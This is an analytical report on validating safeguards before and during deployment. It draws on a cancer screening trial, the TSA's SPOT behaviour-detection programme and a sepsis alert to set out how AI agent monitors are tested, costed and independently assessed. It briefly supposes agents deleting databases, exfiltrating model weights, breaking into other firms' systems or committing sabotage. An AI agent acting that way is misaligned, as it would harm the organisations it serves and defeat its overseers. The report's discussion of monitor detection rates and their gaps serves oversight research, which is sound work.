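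The test gave few false alarms but missed most of the cancers diagnosed within a year of a blood sample. Neal, Dolly and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a multi-cancer early detection test*, report a false-positive rate of 0.45% and a precision of 52.0% over the three rounds. The test detected 30.7% of the cancers that doctors diagnosed within that year, and it found one cancer for every 210 tests.

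The researchers had agreed in advance to judge the trial by its primary endpoint, a reduction in diagnoses at stage III or IV among 12 types of cancer that cause most cancer deaths. At these stages the cancer is usually large or has spread. The researchers projected a fall of about 20% when they planned the trial, but 706 people in the tested group and 688 in the control group had such a diagnosis, a rate ratio of 1.03 (95% interval 0.92 to 1.14).

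| 12 prespecified cancer types | Tested group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| People diagnosed at stage III or IV (primary endpoint) | 706 | 688 |
| People diagnosed at stage IV | 342 | 397 |
| Cancers at stage I or II | 647 | 559 |

Stage IV diagnoses fell by 14%, with an interval from a 26% reduction to no change. The fall was larger in the later rounds, at 22% in the second and 26% in the third. But stage III cancers rose from 287 to 360, which offset the fall. The trial missed its primary endpoint, which ended formal testing under its rules, so the stage IV result is a reason for further study but does not demonstrate a benefit.

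The test's maker, GRAIL (2026), announced a substantial reduction in stage IV diagnoses in the headline of its May press release and acknowledged the missed endpoint in the line below. It also said that the test had increased cancer detection fourfold. In Sasieni and colleagues' figures, screening of any kind detected 1,173 cancers in the tested group and 290 in the control group. Adding a second screening test will nearly always increase the number of cancers detected by screening, whether or not anyone benefits. Overall, only 237 more people were diagnosed with cancer in the tested group than in the control group, so most of the 937 cancers that Galleri found would probably have been diagnosed during the trial anyway.

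Finding those cancers sooner may still have helped. Emergency diagnoses, which tend to have worse outcomes, fell from 286 to 225. LBC's *Blood test to detect multiple cancers before symptoms appear ‘feasible at scale’* quotes Julie Gralow, chief medical officer of the American Society of Clinical Oncology, who saw encouraging trends but stressed that the trial had not met its predefined goal.

Earlier diagnosis may also have hidden a benefit. If Galleri finds a stage III cancer in one group while an identical cancer in the other group remains undiagnosed, the tested group looks worse until the second cancer is diagnosed. Sasieni and colleagues consider this a likely part of the explanation. It fits the change in the rate ratio for stages III and IV combined, which was 1.19 in the first round, when the test found cancers that had built up over years, and 0.88 in the third. Longer follow-up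 should show whether the difference between the groups disappears. It should also help distinguish early diagnosis from overdiagnosis, which is not possible with the current data.

Even a clear fall in late-stage cancer would not have proved that the multicancer test saves lives. *Clinical Significance of a Multicancer Screening Trial With Stage-Based End Points* notes that this was the first screening trial to use late-stage cancer as its primary endpoint. The established measure is deaths from cancer, but data on deaths takes longer to collect. The researchers will compare deaths three and six years after the final visits, but the trial is too small to detect a difference reliably.

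The number of tests needed per result depends on which result is counted. The trial used 210 tests for each cancer found. If the reduction of 55 in people with stage IV diagnoses is a real effect, it used about 3,600 tests for each one avoided. The number of tests per death prevented is still unknown. The trial recorded side effects systematically only until a person's referral, so its safety figures do not fully cover the scans and biopsies that followed 864 false alarms.

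### What AI safeguards cost

No published trial of an AI safeguard is comparable to this one, but companies and researchers have measured some of the drawbacks of safeguards. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that Anthropic's first misuse classifiers increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7% and raised refusals by the 0.38 percentage points described earlier. In a service with a million conversations a day, that would mean 3,800 more refusals, most of them presumably of harmless requests. Because the 23.7% is relative to the guarded model's own computing, the same classifiers would add a smaller percentage to a larger model.

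The 2026 successor, which uses a two-stage design to reduce computation, flags 0.05% of traffic, or 500 in a million. This figure is not quite comparable with its predecessor's, which is the increase in refusals over an unguarded model, but the two suggest that the burden on ordinary users has fallen severalfold.

Neither refusal figure measures how much a refusal affects the user. Someone asking out of curiosity loses a minute, while a toxicologist may lose an afternoon or switch to another service. The figures also exclude the cost of staff who build the classifiers and handle complaints, and the cost of validation. Anthropic's outside testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on an early prototype and were offered bounties of up to $15,000.

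More expensive monitors are not always better. In the penetration-testing study by Caldwell and colleagues, the most accurate judge was GLM-5.2, which anyone can download. It cost about a third as much per action as the best proprietary judge. In the cheapest setup, the judge received fixed rules and the proposed action but not the user's request, and it caught almost no violations.

Companies can also save computing by giving a compute-intensive monitor less to read. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) describes a system in which simple rules select risky actions, such as sending data out after opening a sensitive file, and a language-model auditor examines only those actions, before they take effect. The test used 149 recorded runs by workplace agents, 81 of them harmful.

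| | Auditing every action | Auditing selected actions |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful runs detected | 81.5% | 72.8% |
| Harmless runs flagged | 11.8% | 5.9% |
| Audits per run | 8.15 | 2.33 |
| Tokens per run | 47,800 | 14,600 |

The rules cut token use by 69% but lost seven detections. Of the 59 that remained, 14 are doubtful. The auditor was Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Anthropic's safety filters sometimes refused to process a harmful record. Zhang and colleagues counted each refusal as a flag, and these 14 detections had no other basis. Without them, the detection rate could be as low as 55.6%. The rate for auditing every action is uncertain for the same reason and could be as low as 64.2%.

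Selective auditing may save more money by reducing false alarms than by using fewer tokens. Across 100,000 runs, 100 of them harmful, it would use about 3.3 billion fewer tokens than auditing everything, saving roughly $10,000 at an assumed $3 per million. It would also raise about 5,900 fewer false alarms. The system shuts down any agent it flags, so if each wrongful shutdown costs $20 in lost work, avoiding them would save another $118,000. Selective auditing would miss about nine more harmful runs, a loss of $45,000 if each catch is worth $5,000. On these figures, the company should audit selectively, though it should audit everything if false alarms are left out of the calculation.

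That larger saving is uncertain because it comes from 68 harmless runs, in which one system raised four false alarms and the other raised eight. On a separate validation set, selective auditing flagged 24.2% of harmless runs. A company choosing between the two systems should therefore measure false alarms on its own traffic before considering token prices.

### Catastrophic harm and break-even analysis

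The flagging rule depends on the size of a loss and its probability, and nobody can measure either for an unprecedented catastrophe. If a disaster would cost $10 billion and a review had a 15% chance of preventing it, the rule would require reviewers to read any transcript with more than a one in 75 million chance of leading to the disaster. No monitor can rule out harm with that much confidence, so the company would have to read everything. The rule would justify almost any expense if the assumed loss were larger, and no expense if the probability were set to zero because nothing like the disaster has happened. Critics can fairly object that the result only reflects the assumptions.

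Break-even analysis avoids guessing the probability. The analyst works out how likely the disaster would have to be for a safeguard to pay for itself, then considers whether that is believable. John Mueller and Mark Stewart used this approach to examine American spending on counter-terrorism, asking how many attacks the spending would have to prevent to justify its cost. For a monitor:

break-even probability = yearly cost / (loss × share of the risk removed)

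In the previous section's worked example, the whole pipeline prevented about 15% of harm. If it costs $15 million a year and the disaster would cost $10 billion, the break-even probability is $15 million / ($10 billion × 0.15), or 1% a year. People who disagree about the probability can still agree on whether to buy the monitor if their estimates are on the same side of 1%. Considering this disaster alone, estimates of 3% and 20% both justify buying it, while estimates of one in 10,000 and one in a million do not.

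The method does not help when informed estimates fall on both sides of 1%, as they may well do for AI catastrophes. The break-even point also changes with the other inputs. It falls to 0.1% if the disaster would cost $100 billion, and rises to 10% if the pipeline removes only 1.5% of the risk. The share of risk removed is especially uncertain because a company measures it on ordinary misbehaviour and constructed cases, and an agent capable of causing a catastrophe may be much harder to catch.

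Some losses, such as human extinction, have no agreed price. As the assumed loss grows, the break-even probability approaches zero and every safeguard passes the cost-benefit test. Analysts can still rank safeguards against the same disaster, because its probability and the size of the loss affect each safeguard equally and cancel out. If the monitor removes 15% of the risk for $15 million and isolating the agents from the internet removes 10% for $5 million, isolation costs half as much per percentage point and the company should buy it first. The ranking does not show how much to spend in total, and it depends on two estimates of risk reduction that nobody can check against past catastrophes.

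## When to deploy: validation before and during wide use

An organization often has to decide whether to deploy a monitor before it knows how well the monitor works. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the checkpoints at US airports, deployed a programme to watch passengers for suspicious behaviour and tested it afterwards. Ten years after the first trials, the TSA still could not show that the programme worked.

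### Behaviour detection at US airports

TSA began testing Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT) in October 2003. Pairs of officers watched people queueing at a checkpoint and gave them points for signs of stress, fear or deception. Officers questioned and searched any passenger whose points passed one threshold, which took 13 minutes on average. They called the police if the points passed a second threshold or the search turned up something such as a forged document.

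The first trials of SPOT, at several New England airports in 2003 and 2004, tested whether officers could carry out the procedure in a working airport, not whether it found dangerous people. TSA began deploying SPOT nationally in November 2006. The number of officers grew almost fifteenfold between March 2007 and July 2009, and by 2012 about 3,000 worked at 176 airports. The programme cost about $200 million a year, and about $900 million in total from 2007 to 2012.

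In *Aviation Security* (2010), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, found that TSA had deployed SPOT nationwide before establishing that behaviour could reliably identify dangerous passengers in an airport. TSA had also expanded the programme without a cost-benefit analysis and had no measure of its effect on security. Paul Ekman, a psychologist whose work on facial expressions TSA had cited in support of SPOT, told GAO that nobody had done credible research on whether the points system worked in airports. He also said research was needed on how long officers could watch a queue before fatigue made them less effective.

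TSA tracked the programme by its referrals and arrests. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2013) gives the totals for 49 airports in fiscal years 2011 and 2012.

| Step | Passengers | Share of the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Questioned and searched | about 61,000 | |
| Referred to police | about 8,700 | 14% |
| Arrested | 365 | 4% |

Police arrested 0.6% of the passengers officers searched. At 13 minutes each, the searches took about 13,000 hours, or 36 hours per arrest. Like any activity count, these totals don't measure the detection rate.

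An arrest was also a poor measure of the harm SPOT existed to prevent. The programme's database listed six reasons for arrest: forged documents, immigration status, outstanding warrants, suspected drugs, undeclared currency and "other". TSA officials said air marshals had sent 50 to 60 referrals to other agencies to check for links to terrorism, but TSA rarely, if ever, heard what those agencies found.

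Officers differed in how many passengers they flagged, from none to 26 per 160 hours worked. At least 76 of the 2,199 officers GAO studied were not connected with any referral in two years. Some of this variation may be legitimate, because airports have different passengers, but 21 of 25 officers interviewed said colleagues could interpret some of the signs differently. TSA planned to measure agreement between officers in 2014, more than seven years after national deployment began. It could have measured this before deployment by asking officers to score the same staged recordings.

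Counting referrals may also have distorted the officers' behaviour. When TSA investigated complaints at Newark airport, it found that officers widely believed making more referrals led to promotion. It also concluded that a manager there had directed some profiling of passengers by race, ethnicity or nationality. If managers reward referrals, officers can make more of them without finding more threats.

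### The comparison with random selection

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes TSA, published a validation study of SPOT in April 2011. At 43 airports, officers screened 23,265 passengers selected by SPOT's rules and 71,589 selected at random. Passengers counted as high-risk if they carried forged documents or serious prohibited items, or if police arrested them. SPOT was 4 to 52 times as likely as random selection to find a high-risk passenger, depending on the outcome.

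A random comparison group is useful because it shows what officers would find by searching passengers at random. But TSA collected the data unevenly. It added 18 airports more than seven months into the study, when the original ones were not screening enough randomly chosen passengers. As a result, 61% of the random group passed through between July and September, against 33% of the SPOT group. If summer holidaymakers are less likely than other travellers to carry forged documents, this alone would make SPOT look better.

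The officers also knew how each passenger had been selected, and may have searched more carefully when they expected to find something. Some officers did not select passengers at random. At one airport, they called out a number that came to mind, such as seven, and picked the seventh passenger. A member of the study's advisory panel suggested to GAO that one group of officers could have selected all the passengers and a different group could have searched them.

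The comparison of arrests was also skewed, because passengers selected by SPOT were much more likely than random passengers to meet an officer who could arrest them. Both groups had the same second threshold for a call to the police, but SPOT passengers already had enough points to pass the first threshold, while random passengers started with few or none.

The effect could be large. Suppose 1% of passengers in each group have an outstanding warrant, and the police find it whenever they check. If the police check 20% of the SPOT group and 1% of the random group, they will arrest 0.2% of the SPOT group and 0.01% of the random group. SPOT would appear 20 times as effective even though it selected people with warrants no better than chance did. A company makes the same mistake if its reviewers spend an hour on each flagged transcript but skim the random ones used for comparison.

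This flaw does not explain the results for forged documents and illegal items, which officers could find without the police. But more careful searches of the SPOT group would have turned up more of both. GAO concluded that the study could not demonstrate that SPOT worked.

An earlier study of a similar programme abroad shows why the comparison group matters. Passengers selected for their behaviour were more likely than passengers chosen at random to face further questioning by security officials. The difference disappeared when the researchers compared the selected passengers with others who shared their physical characteristics, so they attributed the original result more to profiling than to behaviour.

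Even a flawless version of the DHS study would have had to use other offenses as a proxy for terrorism. About 1.3 billion people passed through checkpoints at SPOT airports in two years. If ten of them had been planning an attack, a random sample of 71,589 would have had about a one in 1,800 chance of including even one. The study therefore measured how well officers found smugglers and people with forged papers, who may behave differently from someone planning an attack.

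### TSA's defence and the end of the programme

In 2013, GAO advised DHS to limit SPOT's funding until TSA had scientifically validated evidence. DHS rejected the advice, so GAO asked Congress to consider the lack of evidence when it set the budget.

TSA defended deploying early mainly by citing the urgency of the threat. It said SPOT addressed dangers that other layers of security might miss, and that nobody had rigorously validated a comparable programme. The lack of validation elsewhere is a reason not to single TSA out, but it also meant TSA had no proven model to copy. TSA cited the Israeli airline El Al as an inspiration, but El Al interviews every passenger and carried about 3.6 million in 2008.

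DHS also disputed the research GAO relied on, reviews of more than 400 studies in which people detected deception 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In *Strategic Improvements to TSA SPOT Program* (2015), Cotton, a TSA employee writing in a personal capacity, develops this objection, arguing that students telling trivial lies in a laboratory reveal little about someone with a great deal to hide. This doubt about the laboratory evidence is reasonable, although the reviews also included some studies of high-stakes lies, such as police interviews with an accused murderer. But discounting the research does not show that SPOT works. For evidence of that, Cotton relies on the 2011 comparison with random selection.

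Cotton also argues that officers can move quickly to where they are needed, look for malicious intent without knowing what weapon to expect, and deter attackers who cannot predict what an officer will do. These advantages are plausible, but nobody had measured the deterrent effect. He concedes that TSA selected and trained officers badly and had no adequate way to hold them accountable for results. He proposes judging them by arrests and prohibited items found per referral. That ratio resembles precision, so an officer could improve it by referring only the most obvious cases and missing more of the others.

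DHS also argued that removing one layer of security might weaken the rest. In *Aviation Security*, GAO testimony to a House subcommittee, Lord (2013) replied that TSA had never compared SPOT with other screening methods, so nobody knew what the programme contributed. He added that TSA had previously withdrawn equipment it found ineffective or unnecessary.

The cost-benefit analysis might have settled some of this, but TSA never did it. TSA's return-on-investment analysis of December 2012 concluded that the officers were integral to checkpoint screening. It used the 2011 study as evidence of their effectiveness and considered only a catastrophic attack. It also assumed that an officer could meaningfully assess 450 passengers an hour, or one every eight seconds, though TSA collected no data on this. A companion analysis recommended adding 584 positions at about $42 million a year. In August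 2013, TSA officials said they still planned a cost-benefit analysis but had not begun one, and GAO closed its recommendation as "not implemented".

TSA later reduced the number of behaviour detection officers, and by 2017 it had ended the separate job and moved the work to ordinary screeners. In another review that year, GAO examined 178 sources that TSA had cited for a shortened list of 36 signs and found no valid evidence for 28 of the signs.

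### A sepsis alert and a passenger-rating system

Hospitals repeated part of this history with a computer model that scores patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Patients do better if doctors treat sepsis early. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the model, supplied by the electronic health records company Epic, before outsiders had published a large test of it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) checked the model against 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis.

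| | Epic sepsis model, 2021 validation |
|---|---|
| Patients flagged | 18% |
| Detection rate | 33% |
| False-positive rate | 17% |
| Precision | 12% |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.63 |

Epic's own documents had given areas under the curve from 0.76 to 0.83. The study covered only one health system and the original version of the model. In 2022, Epic changed how the model defined sepsis and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' records before using it. Still, the study shows that a hospital could easily have checked the original model. The records already contained each patient's eventual diagnosis, so the researchers did not have to change anyone's treatment.

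Researchers at Michigan later found that the model did little better than guessing when they counted only the predictions made before doctors had begun to suspect sepsis. Some of the model's inputs, such as the tests doctors had ordered, evidently reflected the doctors' own suspicions. An evaluation could overrate an AI monitor in the same way if it credited the monitor for flagging a session after an engineer had already asked the AI why it deleted something.

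An alert with poor accuracy can still help in the right setting. In a randomised test with about 600 patients in an Ohio emergency department, patients received antibiotics roughly 40 minutes sooner when doctors and pharmacists saw the Epic sepsis alert. This result is compatible with the Michigan study, which measured how well the model predicted sepsis rather than how staff responded to its warnings, and a hospital needs both kinds of evidence.

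Congress took a stricter approach to the second Computer-Assisted Passenger Prescreening System (CAPPS II), which TSA was developing when it first tested SPOT. CAPPS II would have checked passengers' details against government and commercial databases and given each passenger a risk score. In 2003, Congress allowed TSA to test the system but barred it from spending money on deployment until GAO had reported on eight conditions. TSA had to show that the system's predictions were accurate and that database errors would not lead to large numbers of false positives, and it had to give passengers a way to appeal.

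In February 2004, GAO reported that TSA had fully met only one of Congress's conditions for CAPPS II, the creation of an oversight board. DHS cancelled the program later that year. Congress attached similar conditions to its successor, Secure Flight, which began operating in 2009.

Congress could enforce its conditions on CAPPS II because it set them before deployment, made funding depend on them, and asked an outside body to judge whether TSA had met them. Advice on SPOT came after TSA had hired thousands of officers. But the strict approach had a drawback, since airlines kept using older passenger checks for another five years.

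### Criteria to set in advance

Medicine has had a checklist of ten criteria for this decision since 1968, when Wilson and Jungner wrote *Principles and Practice of Screening for Disease* for the World Health Organization. The table applies six of them to AI monitors and to SPOT.

| Criterion | Question for an AI monitor | SPOT |
|---|---|---|
| The problem is important | How much damage could the agent do? | Met: an attack could kill hundreds |
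| It has a recognizable early stage | Does the agent leave a sign before the damage is done? | Unproven |
| A suitable test exists | What are the error rates at the threshold in use? | TSA had not measured them |
| Staff agree whom to treat | Who does what after a flag? | Partly met: officers had thresholds but interpreted the signs differently |
| Diagnosis and treatment are available | Can someone investigate the flag and stop the agent? | Partly met: police could decline to respond |
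| The cost is reasonable | Would the money prevent more harm elsewhere? | TSA never completed the analysis |

The UK National Screening Committee, which advises British ministers, uses a longer list based on these criteria. Besides an accurate test, it looks for evidence from high-quality randomised trials that a programme reduces deaths or illness, and asks whether the benefits outweigh harms such as overdiagnosis and false alarms. It also expects adequate staff and a plan for monitoring quality before the programme starts.

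An AI company can write down its criteria before it sees any results. It needs to define the harm, the highest tolerable false-positive rate, the lowest acceptable detection rate, the review budget and the one outcome that will count as success. Committing to a single outcome prevents supporters from later choosing whichever figure sounds most impressive, as they could with the DHS study of SPOT, where results ranged from 4 to 52 times better than random selection.

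### Testing in stages

A new monitor can then pass through four stages, each of which puts more people or work at risk than the one before.

| Stage | What happens | What it can establish | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective test | The monitor reads past and constructed transcripts | Error rates on known cases | Performance on live traffic |
| Silent running | It scores live sessions, but nobody acts on its flags | Number of flags, false-positive rate, speed, coverage | How people and agents respond |
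| Limited pilot | One team's flags go to reviewers or block actions | Review time, escalation, the cost of wrong blocks | Whether harm falls |
| Randomised or stepped rollout | Teams start using it in random order | Whether harm falls, and at what cost | Its effect on very rare disasters |

The retrospective test is the easiest way to reject a bad monitor. If a monitor misses half of the blatant cases its own developers wrote, there is little reason to connect it to live traffic. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because constructed cases may differ from real ones.

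In silent running, nobody acts on the monitor's flags, so the company can see what would have happened without them. Once people do act on flags, a correct flag can look like a false alarm. Suppose a monitor flags an agent that is about to delete a database, and an engineer stops it. The transcript contains no deletion, so a reviewer may later label it harmless and count the flag as an error.

Reviewers still have to read a sample of flagged and unflagged transcripts afterwards. The company also needs an exception for emergencies, because it cannot let an agent send model weights to an outside server just to keep the experiment clean. It should decide beforehand which flags staff will act on and record each time they do.

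A pilot with one team can show what an agent does after a block, which silent running cannot. The agent might find a safer command, give up or try the same thing another way. The pilot can also show how long reviews take and how many legitimate tasks the monitor interrupts. It will usually be too small to measure a detection rate, since at the running example's base rate of 0.1%, 2,000 sessions would contain about two harmful ones.

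To find out whether the monitor reduces harm, the company needs a comparison group. It could randomly assign half its teams to use the monitor, or introduce it in a stepped rollout and compare teams that already have it with teams still waiting for it that week. A new agent model released halfway through would affect both groups.

Suppose agents cause damage in 0.1% of sessions and the monitor halves that rate. A company would need about 47,000 sessions with the monitor and 47,000 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Sessions from the same team tend to resemble one another, which could easily double the number needed. For a harm that occurs once in a million sessions, each group would need about 47 million. No company could therefore use a trial to prove that its monitor prevents catastrophes, though it could test whether the monitor reduces more common kinds of damage.

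The company must also look for damage in the same way in both groups. If it looks mainly by reading the monitor's flags, it will find more damage in the monitored teams and may conclude that the monitor makes agents worse. Random audits and records of lost data can provide a count of damage that does not depend on the monitor.

### When to stop and when to test again

A company should also decide beforehand what results would make it withdraw the monitor. In the earlier example, automatic account suspension is justified only if at least 9.1% of flags are correct. If the first 32 suspensions all turn out to be wrong, the company can withdraw the monitor, because one with 9.1% precision would have less than a 5% chance of being wrong 32 times in a row. For a monitor that only sends transcripts to reviewers, the break-even precision was 0.4%, so 32 false alarms in a row would not be a reason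 to withdraw it.

Checking results repeatedly during a rollout raises the risk of a false positive. A company that compares the two groups ten times, using the usual 5% significance test each time, has about a 19% chance of seeing at least one apparent difference even if the monitor has no effect. Medical trials address this by planning the number of checks and requiring stronger evidence at the early ones. The company can require less evidence to pause for harm than to declare success, because resuming a paused rollout is easier than undoing months of wrongful suspensions.

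Some stopping rules should depend on time. TSA's November 2012 plan allowed three more years before the agency could begin to report on SPOT's effectiveness, and DHS wanted funding to continue at the same level in the meantime. An expiry date would have put the burden on TSA to produce the evidence. Managers could apply the same rule to a provisionally deployed AI monitor by ending its deployment after six months unless someone completes the next stage of testing.

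A system that has passed every stage still needs retesting, because error rates can change over time. Charnock and colleagues suggest that a new outside review should follow certain events, including a major increase in a model's capabilities, new tools or permissions, changes to the monitoring, a serious incident and evidence that a safeguard has failed. The company can use the same list to decide when to rerun its own tests, and it doesn't have to repeat every stage each time.

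| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New threshold | Recalculate the error rates from stored scores |
| New agent model | Retrospective test on its transcripts, then silent running |
| New tools or permissions | Coverage check and new constructed cases |
| New filters or review team | Pilot with planted cases |
| Flags start to block actions or suspend accounts | Pilot, then randomised rollout |
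| A serious incident that the monitor missed | Retrospective test on that incident and variations of it |

A new version of the monitor can run silently beside the old one, so the company can keep its existing protection on. But if the company replaces its agent model every two months and a full validation takes six, it will never finish validating the monitor on a current model. One solution is to leave a small, randomly chosen share of low-risk sessions unmonitored, so that the comparison continues across model releases.

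### Deploying an unvalidated monitor in an emergency

Supporters of deploying early can argue that, if the monitor works, it prevents nothing during every month spent testing it first. Some of the evidence is also available only after deployment, because no laboratory can reproduce all the work agents do or the ways staff respond to flags. And if a company's agents have just broken into another firm's systems, the company can hardly tell the victim that it will start monitoring when a trial ends next year.

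SPOT illustrates the case for validating a system before deploying it. Deploying SPOT used money that TSA could have spent on other protection and created a workforce whose jobs depended on the programme. It also made a fair comparison harder, because TSA had the same officers select both groups of passengers during the validation study, partly to maintain normal security coverage. People who assume an unvalidated system works can also become careless about other safeguards.

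The strength of each argument depends on what happens after a monitor flags a transcript. Suppose a company has the running example's 100,000 transcripts each month and thinks its new monitor has an even chance of working as hoped. If the monitor works, it catches 90 harmful transcripts. If it doesn't, it catches none, and all 1,089 flags are false. A correct flag is worth $5,000, a review costs $20 and a wrongful suspension costs a user $500.

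| Response to a flag | If the monitor works | If it does not | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person reviews the transcript | +$428,000 | −$22,000 | +$203,000 |
| Software suspends the account | −$50,000 | −$545,000 | −$297,000 |

On these assumptions, a three-month delay would cost the company about $610,000 in expected benefits from review but avoid about $890,000 in expected losses from automatic suspension. The company should therefore start reviewing at once and delay automatic suspension until it has evidence of much better precision.

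Passive logging is even easier to justify, because it interrupts nobody and produces the data needed for validation. But the logs may contain private conversations, and a manager may use an untested score to accuse an employee. A company can limit both risks by restricting access, deleting the records on a fixed date and forbidding managers to use the scores for discipline until validation is complete.

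Logging also doesn't protect against damage that an agent can do in seconds. For a few irreversible actions, such as deleting backups or sending model weights outside the company, it may be right to start blocking before the monitor has been validated. Legitimate work rarely requires these actions, so each false alarm might delay work by only a few minutes while a person approves the request. This would not justify blocking every command that an untested monitor flags.

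Under TSA's SPOT programme, watching a queue had almost no effect on passengers, but a flag led to a search and sometimes to police involvement. TSA could have recorded scores for several months without acting on them, then had other officers search a random sample of high-scoring and low-scoring passengers without knowing their scores. This would have cost far less than the national programme and avoided the most serious flaws in the 2011 study.

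### Independent checks

A company that has built and deployed a monitor has reasons to judge it generously, so outsiders should check the evidence, though they can check only what they have access to. DHS convened a panel of 12 researchers and law enforcement professionals to evaluate the SPOT validation study. The panel met for one day, and TSA did not let it see the list of signs, the data or the complete final report. Several members felt this hampered their work. DHS later said the panel had agreed with the study's main conclusion, but GAO disputed that account.

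In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators get access similar to an employee's. They can examine internal systems, question staff and read documents, usually in the company's offices. METR's three-week test of Anthropic's monitoring in March 2026 was the first such assessment of an AI company's internal systems. The second was METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in with Redwood Research.

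The evaluations at Anthropic and OpenAI were both small. At Anthropic, one person tested part of the monitoring of internal agents, and METR's account does not mention any test of how staff escalated and reviewed flags. At OpenAI, the evaluators planned two days on site and spent six. They could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, according to Charnock and colleagues. The AI agents that did much of the analysis were often unreliable and cost about $400,000 to run.

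Even assessments this small are useful, because they can find specific flaws that a company has overlooked. They cannot establish how often a monitor misses harm, because the evaluators looked for weaknesses instead of measuring performance on a representative sample. An assessment that finds no flaws is even harder to interpret, since a single evaluator may have run out of time.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access, including desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then committed to giving independent evaluators employee-like access. These promises go further than one-off visits, which a company may be more willing to arrange when it expects a good result. US nuclear regulators already station at least two resident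 inspectors at each nuclear power plant.

Access alone does not make an assessment independent. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators publish detailed reports at least every quarter and control the text, with the company able to remove only sensitive information. The evaluators should say when a removal affects their conclusions. The paper also mentions that contracts could let a company withdraw before publication. Such a clause might persuade more companies to take part, but if companies withdrew after unfavourable findings, the published assessments would make monitoring look better than it is.

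Evaluators who stay a long time may grow close to the people whose work they judge. Rotating them reduces this risk, but each newcomer has to learn the company's systems, and few organizations have qualified staff to spare. Findings can also go out of date within months, so evaluators have to continue or repeat an assessment to support claims about the monitoring now in use.

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's written risk reports, including a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by the company's models. In its October 2025 review of that report, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but disagreed with parts of the argument. Such a review can expose weak reasoning or missing evidence, but it cannot replace tests of the live system because the reviewers mostly work from what the company has written.

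From 2028, the Illinois law SB 315 will require large AI developers to hire a third party each year for "an independent audit of compliance". They must also publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they use outsiders to assess catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them. But an auditor could confirm that a company did everything it promised in its framework even if its monitor missed most harmful sessions, unless the company had promised to measure how many it misses.
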